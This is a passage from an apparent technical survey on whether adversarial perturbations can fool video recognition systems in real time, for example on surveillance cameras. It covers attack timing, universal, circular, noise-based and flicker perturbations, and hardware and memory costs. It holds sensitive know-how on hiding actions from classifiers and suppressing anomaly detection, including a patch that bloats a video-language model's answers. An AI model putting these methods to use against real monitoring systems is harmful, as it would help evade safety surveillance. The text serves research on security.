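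The perturbation also kept working after the tracker lost the object. Another benchmark restarts the tracker with a new template after every failure. Restarts rose from 69 to 1,524, although the attacker never computed a new perturbation.

To steer the tracker along a chosen path, the attacker computes 12 perturbations, one for each direction, and switches between them. Computing all 12 takes about 96 milliseconds. In 45.6% of frames on OTB100, the tracker stayed within 20 pixels of a false path that ran parallel to the true one.

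This approach works because a tracker of this kind compares every frame with the same template, whereas a clip classifier has no fixed reference. The perturbation also transfers poorly to trackers with a different design. It worked on two close relatives of SiamRPN++, but an older tracker called SiamFC still tracked the object in close to its normal 76% of frames.

The attacker also needs to know where the search region is to place the perturbation there. The tracker centres this region on its own previous output, which an attacker with access only to the video may not see. SPARK's success rate on false paths fell from 74.6% to 46.2% when Guo and colleagues ran it without the attacked tracker's output.

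### How close the measured times come to a frame interval

The survey of attacks on object detectors reports that the two fastest took at most 50 milliseconds per image, while several others took from one minute to more than ten minutes. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* reports 74 to 172 milliseconds per frame on a GPU, depending on the detector and the resolution, and calls this near real time. The attack replaces whole regions of the picture rather than making a small perturbation, but it has to meet the same deadline.

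| Attack | Target | Time per frame | Frame intervals at 30 fps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA generator | Tracker | 8 ms | 0.24 |
| One perturbation from the template | Tracker | 8 ms, once per video | 0.24 for the first frame |
| Fastest attacks in the survey | Object detector | up to 50 ms | up to 1.5 |
| SPARK | Tracker | 62.1 ms | 1.9 |
| PGD from a stored perturbation | Image classifier | 62.5 ms | 1.9 |
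| Object removal | Object detector | 74–172 ms | 2.2–5.2 |

The hardware ranges from an old K80 to a V100, and none of these times includes intercepting, decoding and re-encoding the video. The slower attacks would meet the looser deadlines in the survey. Almost all of them would be fast enough for a system that reads two or three frames per second.

All the targets in the table process one frame at a time, which removes the main difficulty of attacking video. The times show that an attacker can keep up with trackers and detectors, but not whether one can keep up with a classifier that combines 16 or 32 frames.

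### Choosing which moments to attack

An attacker who can't attack everything, or who wants to avoid attention, has to choose when to act. *Online Adversarial Attacks* models this choice mathematically as a stream of n items, of which the attacker may attack at most k. Each item arrives with a value, such as the loss an attack on it would cause, and the attacker's decision about it is final.

With k = 1, this is the secretary problem. An employer interviews n candidates in random order and must hire or reject each one on the spot. The best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% and then hire the next candidate who is better than all of those. This strategy hires the best candidate about 37% of the time (1/e).

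The paper's algorithm, Virtual+, extends this idea to several choices. The attacker watches a first batch of items without attacking and lists the k highest values. The attacker then attacks any later item whose value is at least as high as the lowest on the list, replaces that lowest value with the new one, and stops after k attacks.

The competitive ratio measures how good such a method is. A method has a ratio of C if

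$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(S)\right] \;\ge\; (C + o(1))\, V(S^*)$$

where S is the set of items it picks, S* is the best set in hindsight, V is the total value of a set, and the o(1) term vanishes as the stream gets longer. The average on the left is over all possible orders of the items. Virtual+ guarantees at least 0.427 for two choices, 0.457 for three and 0.477 for four. If the best two items are worth 10 together, Virtual+ will therefore collect at least about 4.27 on average in a long stream, whatever the values of the other items.

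This assumes that the attacker knows the true values. With a closed target, the attacker has to estimate them on a surrogate. If an item that is truly among the best k also ranks among the best k on the surrogate with probability at least γ, the guarantee falls to γ times C at worst.

In the experiments, the stream was a set of test images in random order, and the attacker picked 1,000 of them to attack. The table shows the share of those attacks that fooled the target model.

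| Images | Attack | Random choice | Virtual+ | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | One step | 45.7% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| MNIST (digits) | PGD | 67.9% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | One step | 59.2% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | PGD | 68.6% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | One step | 65.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | PGD | 73.8% | 76.4% | 76.8% |

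PGD did better than the one-step attack when the attacker took images at random, but worse when the attacker selected them with Virtual+. This matters for a live attacker because one step is much faster than PGD's 20. On MNIST, selecting images rather than taking them at random made PGD do worse. The paper attributes this to many failed PGD attacks having a high loss on the surrogate. That doesn't explain why selecting images in hindsight, using the target's own loss, did no better.

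Choosing which perturbations to use saves no computation in these experiments, because the attacker computes one for every item and measures its loss on the surrogate before deciding whether to use it. All of this has to happen before the next item arrives.

Overlapping video clips, unlike shuffled images, also don't arrive in the random order that the guarantee depends on. With a stride of 1, two successive 32-frame clips share 31 frames, so their values will be similar and the easy clips will come in runs. If all the easy clips come early, the attacker will miss them because they fall in the watching phase.

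The attacker also cannot change one clip without changing its neighbours, because each frame belongs to 32 clips. In I3D, eight of the 32 positions in a clip are unusually weak, so a single altered frame would sit at a weak position in eight clips and a stronger one in the other 24. The value of an attack therefore depends on a run of clips and on how the attacker has already changed the surrounding frames.

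The attacker's goal may also rule out waiting for easy moments. Waiting works for someone who wants to cause any three false alarms during a night, but someone who wants to hide a particular event has to attack while it is happening, however difficult that is.

*INTARG* (2026) attacks time-series forecasting models, a setting closer to video in one respect because the data arrive in their natural order. The attacker has full access to the model but keeps only a limited buffer of recent data, and attacks only when the model's confidence is above a threshold. The attacker can make this decision before computing a perturbation, so skipping a time step could also save the computation needed to attack it.

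## Can the perturbation be computed before the video exists?

An attacker who computes the perturbation in advance only has to add it to each incoming frame. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels requires 150,528 additions. One forward pass through the faster ViViT model takes 284.4 billion operations, almost two million times as many.

*Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, the 2019 conference version of a 2018 paper by Li, Neupane and colleagues, compares computing perturbations on an incoming stream with adding a stored one. Computing them takes f × b × n seconds per second of video, where f is the frame rate, b the time for one backward pass and n the number of passes needed per frame. At 30 frames per second, with 20 passes of 35 milliseconds each, that is 21 seconds of computation for every second of video. Adding a stored perturbation takes the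 same small amount of computation per frame, regardless of model size or training time.

In exchange, the perturbation has to work on videos that the attacker has never seen. Some papers use "universal" more loosely. Jacob and colleagues compute their perturbation from frames of the video they add it to, so an attacker could not have it ready before the camera starts.

### Training one perturbation for many videos

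Li and colleagues train a generator that, unlike those described above, never receives the video. It turns 100 random numbers into a 16-frame perturbation, the length of a C3D clip, that changes each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker adds this perturbation to a training clip, runs C3D, and uses the gradient to adjust the generator while leaving C3D unchanged. After training on many clips, the generator's output works on most of them, and the attacker can store that output and discard the generator.

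A perturbation that causes errors everywhere would attract attention. One early version made C3D label archery as "swing" and biking as "golf swing", and only 45.2% of the clips that the attacker had no interest in kept their correct label. Li and colleagues therefore train the generator to hide one action and spare the others:

$$\min_G\;\; \lambda\sum_{x\in X_{\text{hide}}}-\log\left[1-Q(x+G(z))\right]\;+\sum_{x\in X_{\text{spare}}}-\log Q(x+G(z))$$

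G(z) is the generator's output and Q is the score, between 0 and 1, that C3D gives to the clip's correct class. If Q is 0.9 for a clip that the attacker wants to hide, the first term adds 2.3 to the total, and if Q is 0.1 it adds only 0.1. The second term applies to clips of any other action and grows as Q falls, which penalizes the attacker for lowering their scores. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

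When the action to hide was "apply lipstick", the extra term raised the share of other clips that C3D labelled correctly from 45.2% to 88.03%. C3D mislabelled 84.49% of the lipstick clips with the term and 84.01% without it, so sparing the other actions did not make the attack less successful here. But these figures are for a perturbation that starts at the same frame as the clip.

### The boundary effect

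A live attacker can't count on that, which causes the boundary effect described earlier. If the attacker repeats a 16-frame perturbation, p₁ to p₁₆, along the stream and a clip starts at the attacker's frame 9, the clip contains p₉ to p₁₆ followed by p₁ to p₈. Even if the first clip lines up, a stride of 8 misaligns every second clip.

Li and colleagues measured how much a frame's position in a clip affects the perturbation. They ran a standard iterative attack on the UCF-101 test videos, starting the clip at each of the 16 possible frames, and compared the perturbations it produced for the same frame. When a frame was fifth in one clip and ninth in another, the correlation between its two perturbations was only 0.39, where 1 means identical in pattern and 0 means unrelated.

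A low correlation doesn't prove that a misaligned perturbation fails, since two different perturbations can both fool a model. The success rates are more direct evidence. For one lipstick video, the trained perturbation worked when it was offset by 0, 1, 2 or 15 frames and failed at the other 12. An offset of 15 is nearly aligned because the perturbation repeats every 16 frames. Over the whole test set, the success rate fell from 84.49% with perfect alignment to an average of 68.26% over all alignments.

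The attacker doesn't know where the model's clips begin, so a clip can contain the end of one copy of the perturbation followed by the start of the next. Training on more varied clips doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues had already trained on clips cut at every possible point, which makes the whole perturbation work on any clip, but they never tested this split version during training. Delaying the stream for a moment would let the attacker see which action is taking place, but not where the clips begin.

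### A perturbation with no beginning

The solution is to train on the misaligned versions too. If the attacker repeats a perturbation of four frames end to end, any four consecutive frames carry 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2 or 4-1-2-3. With 16 frames there are 16 of these cyclic shifts, and the new objective adds up the loss over all of them:

$$\min_G\; \sum_{o}\Big\{\lambda\sum_{x\in X_{\text{hide}}}-\log\left[1-Q(x+\mathrm{Roll}(G(z),o))\right]+\sum_{x\in X_{\text{spare}}}-\log Q(x+\mathrm{Roll}(G(z),o))\Big\}$$

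Roll shifts the perturbation by o frames and moves the frames that drop off one end to the other. Computing the whole sum takes 16 times as many passes per training clip, but an attacker can approximate it by drawing one random shift at each step. Either way, the extra computation happens during training, and using the perturbation takes no more computation than before.

Li and colleagues also tried a simpler version that adds the same single-frame perturbation to every frame of the video. Shifting it in time doesn't change it, so it can't be misaligned with the video, and it consists of 37,632 numbers instead of 602,112. The table shows the share of clips of the hidden action that C3D mislabelled. The first action comes from UCF-101 and the other two from Jester.

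| Hidden action | No attack | Ordinary, all alignments | Circular, all alignments | Single frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply lipstick | 4.5% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| Slide hand right | 12.9% | 52.4% | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Shake hand | 6.3% | 57.8% | 79.0% | 70.9% |

The circular version did much better than the ordinary one on all three actions. For lipstick and sliding the hand, a single repeated frame did about as well as the circular version. The single frame's lipstick figure is slightly uncertain, because the paper lists the circular perturbation's two success rates in reverse order beside it and may have reversed the single frame's too. If so, the correct figure is 83.4%, which would not change the conclusion.

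The single-frame perturbation was weakest on the shaking hand, whose motion is unlike that of any other gesture in Jester. In that test, it also disrupted the gestures it was meant to spare. C3D labelled only 54.8% of them correctly, compared with 89.9% without an attack, and a supervisor would probably notice the drop. Li and colleagues found that the frames of the circular perturbations were nearly alike for UCF-101 but changed visibly over time for Jester. They suggest that C3D identifies the actions in UCF-101 mostly from appearance, which would also explain why one repeated frame is enough for that dataset.

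The circular perturbation still depends on which frames the system keeps. If the system keeps only every other frame, as NVIDIA's sample program can, a clip contains p₁, p₃, p₅ and so on, which is not one of the 16 shifts. The single-frame version does not depend on which frames are kept.

All these results come from one classifier. The attacker has the classifier's parameters and training data, can alter the stream, and trains a separate generator for each action they want to hide. Li and colleagues used 16 GPUs for this training.

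### Replacing the pixels with a noise function

An attacker can also search for a good perturbation without computing gradients, provided that a few numbers are enough to describe it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, do this with U3D, which takes its patterns from computer graphics. Graphics programs use noise functions to draw natural-looking textures. One version of U3D uses Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern:

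$$N(x,y,t)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{\Lambda} p\left(\frac{2^{\ell}x}{\lambda_x},\,\frac{2^{\ell}y}{\lambda_y},\,\frac{2^{\ell}t}{\lambda_t}\right)$$

Here p is the basic noise, x and y give the position in the frame, and t is the frame number. The three wavelengths λ set how quickly the pattern changes across the width, the height and time. Each layer ℓ is twice as fine as the one before, and Λ sets the number of layers. A sine function with an adjustable period then turns the result into a change in brightness. Five numbers therefore determine the change to every pixel of every frame. The other version, based on Gabor noise, needs only three.

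To choose these numbers, the attacker runs 500 public videos through a surrogate model, with and without the perturbation, and measures how far the outputs of the model's layers move apart:

$$\max_{s}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{v,\tau}\Big[\sum_{d}\big\lVert f_d(v)-f_d(v+\mathrm{Trans}(\xi_s,\tau))\big\rVert_2\Big]$$

The vector s holds the parameters, ξ_s is the perturbation they produce, and f_d is the output of layer d after rescaling. Trans shifts the perturbation in time by a random τ to deal with the boundary effect during the search. The objective doesn't use the videos' labels. Xie and colleagues wanted the perturbation to disturb features many models share rather than exploit a single model's final decision.

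The search uses particle swarm optimisation, which adjusts twenty candidate sets of parameters over at most 40 rounds. Each round moves every candidate towards its own best values so far and the best values found by any candidate. The search took 847 seconds for Perlin noise and 789 for Gabor noise. Three other search methods reached similar success rates, within about three percentage points, in 822 to 2,267 seconds.

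The table shows success rates with a budget of 8/255. The surrogate was C3D, and the 500 videos came from HMDB51. UCF Crime consists of long surveillance videos, in which the target models look for unusual events.

| Perturbation | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, UCF Crime | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, UCF Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 5.3% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| U3D, random parameters | 43.2% | 52.6% | 40.3% | 51.8% |
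| Circular (Li and colleagues) | 80.2% | 83.6% | 54.4% | 45.8% |
| U3D, Perlin | 82.6% | 92.1% | 80.4% | 87.1% |
| U3D, Gabor | 85.4% | 93.4% | 82.9% | 90.2% |

The noise function fooled the models on 40% to 53% of videos even with random parameters. That attack needs no surrogate model, search or knowledge of the target. Fifteen minutes of searching raised the success rate by 35 to 43 percentage points.

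U3D lost little when the target was I3D instead of the surrogate, while the circular perturbation dropped from 80.2% to 54.4% on UCF-101. The comparison is a little unfair to the circular perturbation, which Li and colleagues designed to hide one action without affecting the others. Xie and colleagues presumably had to train it without the term that spares other actions in order to fool a model on a whole dataset. U3D has no such term, so it makes a classifier produce wrong labels of every kind. This is less of a drawback against an anomaly detector. In a video of a road accident, U3D kept the anomaly score close to zero throughout, which would not look suspicious.

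Misalignment with the video hardly affected the perturbation's success. When Xie and colleagues started the perturbation at ten different moments in each video, the success rates in the table fell by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

In use, the attack took 14 to 17 milliseconds per frame, about half a frame interval. Adding the perturbation took only 4 to 7 milliseconds of this, and decoding and re-encoding the video took most of the rest, so the attacker's computation was no longer the slowest part of the attack.

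U3D was also harder to see. When Xie and colleagues showed students pairs of videos, the students reported a difference in 3.6% of the pairs with a U3D perturbation and 85.4% of those with the circular one. Li and colleagues had called their changes "quasi-imperceptible". The two budgets are close (8 and 10 levels), so the smoothness of the noise probably matters more than its size.

### One colour offset per frame

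A flickering perturbation is simpler still. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) shift the red, green and blue values of each frame by three numbers, which are the same for every pixel but can change from frame to frame. A viewer may mistake this for a change in the lighting, and a coloured lamp could produce it. The I3D model they attack takes clips of 90 frames, so the perturbation has 3 × 90 = 270 variables, compared with 13.5 million if each colour of each pixel had a separate value in every frame.

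The optimisation has to fool the model while keeping the flicker hard to notice. One penalty limits the size of the offsets. Another limits how much they change between frames and how abruptly that change speeds up or reverses, because people notice sudden flashes more than slow drifts.

Pony and colleagues computed the same kind of perturbation for a single video, for a whole class of action and for all videos. Their results show the drawback of making a perturbation universal more clearly than the other attacks do. The mean change is given in levels out of 255.

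| Computed for | I3D fooled | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| One video | 100% | 3 |
| One class of action | 90.2% | 33 |
| All videos | 93.0% | 40 |
| All videos, any alignment | 83.1% | 46 |

A flicker made for one video changes each colour by about three levels. One that works on any video has to be about 15 times as strong. Most of that increase comes from going from one video to one class, and going from one class to all 400 adds much less. Making the flicker independent of alignment also lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. Pony and colleagues acknowledge that a viewer can see the strongest versions, and suggest using them on systems that nobody watches.

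The universal flicker mostly fails at smaller budgets. Capped at 5% of the brightness range, about 13 levels, it fooled I3D on 26.2% of videos. The rate rose to 58.4% at 10%, 78.1% at 15% and 93.0% at 20%. Random flicker at the 20% cap reached up to 48.0%, so up to about half of the effect comes from the brightness of the flicker alone.

U3D's Perlin version has only five parameters and passed 80% with a cap of 8 levels. The datasets and clip lengths differ, but the gap is large enough to show that a universal perturbation doesn't need many variables. Flicker seems to need such large changes because it can't form a pattern within a frame.

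### Universal attacks on newer models

All the classifiers in these tests are convolutional or recurrent networks from 2018 or earlier. The universal attacks of 2025 and 2026 mostly target other kinds of video model.

*Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) attacks SAM 3, which succeeds SAM 2 and also lets users describe the object in words. Like SAM 2, SAM 3 relies on a memory, and it permanently keeps the representation of the object that it stores at the first frame. Shen and colleagues train a single frame of perturbation that, in the first frame, pushes this representation towards what the model would store if there were no object. In later frames, the perturbation evens out the model's internal map of the picture, so that no place stands out as a match.

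With a budget of 10/255, SAM 3's score on the standard test set DAVIS 2017 fell from 92.2 to 8.4 out of 100. The best earlier universal attack, which Shen and colleagues retrained in the same way, lowered the score to 55.4. On MOSEv2, a harder set where SAM 3 scores 60.3 without an attack, the new perturbation lowered the score to 24.6. Training used eight frames from each video and took ten passes through the training set on a single graphics card.

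The perturbation also works if the attacker starts late. When it began at frame 20, SAM 3 lost at least half of its accuracy on 88.1% of the frames that it would otherwise have tracked, compared with 68.5% for a version trained only on first frames. As with the boundary effect, the attacker has to train the perturbation for the point in the video where it will start, as well as for the kinds of videos it will be applied to.

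Models that answer questions about videos seem to resist faint full-frame patterns better. Tang and colleagues found that noise over the whole frame loses much of its effect when the model compresses its input, so they train a small patch that replaces one corner of every frame. On driving videos, the patch increased the average answer length of one such model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, from 28 to 334 tokens and its response time from 1.1 to 9.4 seconds. These figures don't show whether a stored patch could also make the model misreport an event.

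Huang and colleagues found a single repeated frame too weak against the video encoder they target, so they optimise a perturbation of several frames over a sliding window. They make it universal only for videos of one person. Li and colleagues' success with a single frame may therefore depend on classifiers that make little use of motion.

None of these three attacks targets a transformer that classifies actions, the kind of model a new surveillance system might use to recognise a fall or a fight. The evidence on universal perturbations against such models is mostly indirect.

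### When the training pays off

An attacker who trains once and then attacks N clips spends, in total,

$$C_{\text{train}} + N\,c_{\text{add}} \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad N\,K\,(t_{\text{forward}}+t_{\text{backward}})$$

where c_add is the tiny cost of adding the stored perturbation to a clip. Training saves computation once N exceeds roughly C_train divided by the cost of attacking one clip. If U3D's search takes 847 seconds and 20 steps of PGD take 0.7 seconds, the break-even point is about 1,200 clips. That is around 21 minutes of video in clips of 32 frames that don't overlap. The two times come from different models and hardware, so this is only an order of magnitude, but a surveillance camera runs all day.

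For a live attacker, the total amount of computation matters less than when it happens. Training has no deadline, so it would be worth doing even if it took a hundred times as long. Sometimes the attacker can skip training altogether. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested X-Transfer, a fixed pattern that its developers had already released.

A stored perturbation works less well when the target differs from what it was trained on. After a search on UCF Crime, U3D's Perlin version fooled C3D on 96.0% of new videos from that collection but on only 80.1% of HMDB51 videos. A search on HMDB51 itself reached 87.3%. Changing the model usually lowers the success rate more. A flicker that Pony and colleagues trained on the 3D network R(2+1)D fooled the closely related R3D on 74.6% of videos, compared with 90.3% for a flicker trained on R3D itself. Shen and colleagues trained a new perturbation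 for each model they attacked.

A defender can also change the model deliberately. Xie and colleagues retrained C3D on videos with universal perturbations and then attacked it with the old Perlin perturbation. The perturbation's success rate fell from 83.7% to 67.4%, and to 42.7% when the retraining used U3D's noise function. Accuracy on unaltered videos also fell, from 86.2% to 78.5% and 77.2% respectively. With a surrogate retrained in the same way, an attacker using U3D could repeat the search in about 15 minutes. The attacks by Li and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues would first need the new model's parameters, which more computing power doesn't provide.

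## What hardware do these attacks use, and what can more of it buy?

Preparing an attack and using it can require very different machines. Li and colleagues trained their universal perturbation on 16 Tesla K80 cards, but adding the stored result to a video takes almost no computing power. Han, Chan and colleagues (2023) used four RTX A5000 workstation cards in *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* to prepare light patterns that make a camera system misread traffic signs. During the attack, their equipment only displays the stored patterns.

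An attack that computes a new perturbation for each video has to do most of its work after the video exists. Lu and colleagues ran TVA on one A40 GPU for most tasks and on a server with four A40s for temporal action detection. Plinskiy and colleagues ran VCR-Bench on an A100.

| Attack or benchmark | Hardware | Work in advance | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation (2018) | 16 K80s | Training a generator | Adding a stored perturbation |
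| Optical attack | 4 RTX A5000s | Optimising the patterns | Displaying a stored pattern |
| CAVALRY-V | 8 A800s | Training a generator | One generator pass per frame |
| ROOM | K80 | Computing a starting point | A few PGD steps, 62.5 ms per image |
| TVA | 1 A40 for most tasks | None | 20 steps, 9.83 s per video |
| VCR-Bench | A100 | None for most attacks | Up to 20 white-box steps, 2.26–35.74 s per video |

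These attacks all use general-purpose hardware. The attack that uses the most GPUs needs the least computation once the stream is running, so the amount of hardware doesn't show whether an attack works live.

### Which work can run side by side

More cards help when an attack involves many independent calculations. Li and colleagues trained on batches of 32 clips, two for each of their 16 cards. The cards have to combine their results before the next batch can start, but each batch finishes much sooner than it would on one card. The 60 queries in one AstFocus step can also run in parallel, as can attacks on separate cameras.

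Successive gradient steps on the same clip can't run in parallel, because each one starts from the result of the last. If a step takes 50 milliseconds, 20 steps take one second. Using 100 cards doesn't shorten that unless they make each step faster. Otherwise, the other 99 cards can only be used to attack 99 other clips at the same time.

Lu and colleagues' timings include both kinds of work. Across runs with one, three and five samples per iteration, the time per video rises linearly, with about 8.5 seconds for each sample and 1.3 seconds for everything else. A single sample therefore seems to have used the A40's full capacity.

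With five cards, the attacker could run the five samples at the same time and cut the time from 44 seconds to about 10. A sixth card would add little, because the 20 iterations still have to run one after another, and each takes about 0.49 seconds, or almost 15 frame intervals.

### Keeping up with the stream but arriving late

Throughput is the number of results a system produces per second, and latency is the time it takes to produce one result. Extra cards can raise an attacker's throughput without lowering latency.

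Suppose the attacker cuts a live stream into 16-frame clips that don't overlap, one every 533 milliseconds, and sends each clip to the next free card. The number of cards needed is the time it takes to attack one clip divided by 533 milliseconds, rounded up.

| Attack time per clip | Cards needed to keep up | Delay after the clip ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s (20 steps of 50 ms) | 2 | 1 s |
| 2.26 s (fastest model in VCR-Bench) | 5 | 2.26 s |
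| 9.83 s (TVA) | 19 | 9.83 s |

With enough cards, the delay no longer grows from clip to clip as it did with one. But each perturbation is still ready only after its clip has ended, so the attacker has to hold the clip back at least until then.

Processing frames in batches has a similar effect. A card that takes 640 milliseconds to process 64 frames together has a throughput of 100 frames per second, but every frame waits at least 640 milliseconds for its result. *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (2024) describes an attack detector that processes 290 frames per second on an RTX 4090. That averages 3.4 milliseconds per frame, but a frame may wait much longer.

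Measuring latency also takes care. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) reports that a generator split across two GPUs, processing one image at a time, took 4.7 milliseconds on Tesla K40s and 0.27 milliseconds on Titan Xs. This 17-fold difference is much larger than the difference in speed between the cards. One possible reason is that a program normally sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting, so its timer can stop before the GPU has finished.

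Gu and colleagues avoided this problem when they timed an object detector. They fixed the processor's clock speed, let it warm up, and timed many repetitions with the GPU's own timers, waiting for the work to finish each time. For the trackers, they also reported the 99th-percentile latency, which only one frame in a hundred exceeds. It was 43 milliseconds for one detector and tracker under attack. A live attacker also needs this kind of figure for generating perturbations, because an attack that meets the deadline on average can still miss it on many frames.

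### Making each step faster

To finish TVA's 20 steps within 533 milliseconds, the attacker would need hardware 18 times as fast as the A40. The fastest attack in VCR-Bench would need hardware 4.2 times as fast as the A100. As a rough guide to how much a better card helps, the attack-detection program processed 78 frames per second on a GTX 1080 Ti, which the paper calls obsolete, and 290 on the RTX 4090, a speed-up of 3.7 times. The A100 came out in 2020, so newer cards might be fast enough for the VCR-Bench attack, but TVA's 18-fold gap is much harder to close.

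A more expensive card isn't always faster either. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, beat both the A100 and the A40 in that test. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) studies attacks that slow object detectors by making them produce too many boxes. The strongest attacks pushed processing time past a frame interval even on an A100, and they had more effect on a shared A100 than on an RTX 4070 Ti with a single user. According to the paper, this is because moving data in and out of memory becomes the bottleneck on fast cards, and users of a shared cloud machine compete for memory bandwidth.

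An attacker can also shorten a single step by dividing the calculations within each layer among several cards, although the cards then have to exchange data at every layer. Putting different layers on different cards doesn't shorten the step, because each card has to wait for the previous layers. Suppose 45 of a step's 50 milliseconds can be divided evenly among the cards and the other 5 can't be divided. Eight cards would reduce the step to 10.6 milliseconds and the 20-step attack from one second to 0.21 seconds. Even with unlimited cards, the attack would take 0.1 seconds, or three frame intervals.

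An attack can also do less work in each step. *ROOM* tests YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), a method developed to speed up adversarial training. YOPO runs the whole network forwards and backwards once, then makes several updates that go through only the first layer and treat the rest of the gradient as fixed.

With 80 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10, PGD from a random start made the model misclassify 79% of images. YOPO's faster updates, also from a random start, raised this to 83%, but starting PGD from ROOM's stored perturbation helped more, raising it to 88%. Combining YOPO and ROOM raised it to 92%.

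### The memory needed for the backward pass

An attacker's card also needs enough memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that are kept for the backward pass. In a 3D convolutional network, their number grows in proportion to clip length. C3D's first layer produces 64 numbers for each pixel position in each frame, or 12.8 million for a 16-frame clip. Its eight convolutional layers together produce 23.4 million numbers, which take up about 94 megabytes at four bytes each.

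Joint attention needs much more memory. The joint version of ViViT compares every pair of tokens 12 times in each of its 12 layers, which produces 1.42 billion numbers for a 32-frame clip with 3,136 tokens. The table shows how memory use, calculated from the models' designs, grows with the size of the clip. It leaves out the parameters and other stored results.

| Stored activations | Frames | Memory |
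|---|---|---|
| C3D, convolutional layers | 16 | 94 MB |
| C3D, convolutional layers | 32 | 187 MB |
| ViViT, joint attention tables | 32 | 5.7 GB |
| ViViT, joint attention tables | 64 | 22.7 GB |

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hardware Accelerator for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Neural Networks* that attacking a network can take much less memory than training it. Computing the weight updates in training requires the input to every layer. An attack doesn't change the weights, so it needs only the gradient with respect to the pixels.

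For a convolutional layer, that gradient depends on the weights but not on the layer's input, so the attacker can discard the input. The usual next operation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The backward pass needs only one bit per number, to record whether it was positive. In Guo, Peng and colleagues' tests on image networks, attacks needed less than a tenth of the storage that training did. For C3D, keeping one bit per number would reduce 94 megabytes to about 3.

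Transformers benefit less because attention multiplies numbers computed from different tokens. The gradient of a product depends on both factors, so the attacker has to keep or recompute them.

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing the activations of only some layers and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. If joint ViViT stored only the input to each layer, it would need the attention tables for one layer at a time, and the 5.7 gigabytes would fall to about 0.6, including the stored inputs.

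Checkpointing would require the program to do most of the forward pass twice. At 58.9 milliseconds for each forward or backward pass, a step would take about 177 milliseconds instead of 118, and 20 steps would take 3.5 seconds instead of 2.4. Because it slows a live attack, checkpointing is useful mainly when the clip wouldn't otherwise fit in memory.

Storing activations in two bytes instead of four halves the memory they need, and many GPUs calculate faster at this lower precision. However, rounding can turn very small gradients into zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it can tolerate errors in the gradient's size, but it doesn't change a pixel value whose gradient is zero.

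Rounding the pixels themselves is riskier. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the common two-byte format bfloat16 represents values above 0.5 only in multiples of 1/256, a spacing barely smaller than a PGD step of 1/255.

Lu and colleagues mention two other ways to save memory when training models to find actions in long videos. Partial backpropagation computes gradients for only part of the network or input, which would leave an attacker without gradients for some frames at that step. Reversible networks reconstruct each layer's input from its output instead of storing it, but an attacker can use this only if the target or surrogate model is already reversible.

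### Embedded boards and purpose-built chips

An attacker who alters the video near the camera may have only a small computer there. Published measurements of how fast such a computer can generate perturbations, or how much power it needs, are hard to find. Gu and colleagues' experiments use a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact NVIDIA computer for robots and cameras, but it runs the target's detector and tracker. The attacker computes the universal perturbation in advance.

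*Can't Slow me Down* gives a rough idea of what a live attacker could do on a similar board. With the paper's defence in place, the smaller Jetson Orin NX ran three generations of the YOLO object detector in 13, 17 and 23 milliseconds per image. A gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass, so if both take the same time, one step would take about 26, 34 or 46 milliseconds.

Only the first of these fits within a frame interval, and it leaves about 7 milliseconds for everything else, including decoding and re-encoding the video. The estimates are slightly too high because the measured times include removing duplicate boxes, which an attack may not need. But a classifier that processes a whole clip at every step would usually take longer.

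Han and colleagues likewise doubt that off-the-shelf embedded hardware can generate perturbations in real time, and give this as a reason for preparing them in advance. *ROOM* leaves hardware acceleration to future work.

Some defenders already use specialised hardware. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022) implements a defence on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The defence finds the part of the picture that contains the attack.

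Guo, Peng and colleagues designed and simulated a chip specifically for computing attacks, but did not build it. The chip uses memristors, components whose electrical resistance can store a number. A grid of memristors holds a layer's weights and multiplies many inputs by them at once.

Because an attack needs less storage than training, the design reduces the main memory buffer from 32 megabytes to 2 and uses the freed space for more grids. A chip of the same area then holds 27,553 grids instead of 16,128, but its estimated power rises from 49.7 to 78.5 watts. A chip limited to 49.7 watts can hold only 17,265 grids, because converting signals between analogue and digital uses most of the power.

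Adding grids has much the same limits as adding graphics cards. At first, extra grids shorten the attack because the chip no longer has to stop to replace one layer's weights with another's. Once the whole network fits, more grids let the chip process several images at once, but each image must still pass through the layers in order. The simulations cover only image models and compare the design's speed with an earlier chip design for training networks. They don't include a time per image that could be compared with a frame interval.

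## Which attacks remain feasible against live surveillance?

Attacks prepared in advance are the most likely to work on a live camera, because they need almost no computation once the video is running. The perturbation still has to work on a system that typically compresses the video, sends it over a network, resizes it, drops some frames and smooths the scores. Most laboratory tests leave these steps out, and none of the experiments described here attacked a surveillance system in operation.

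### What happens to a perturbation on the way to the model

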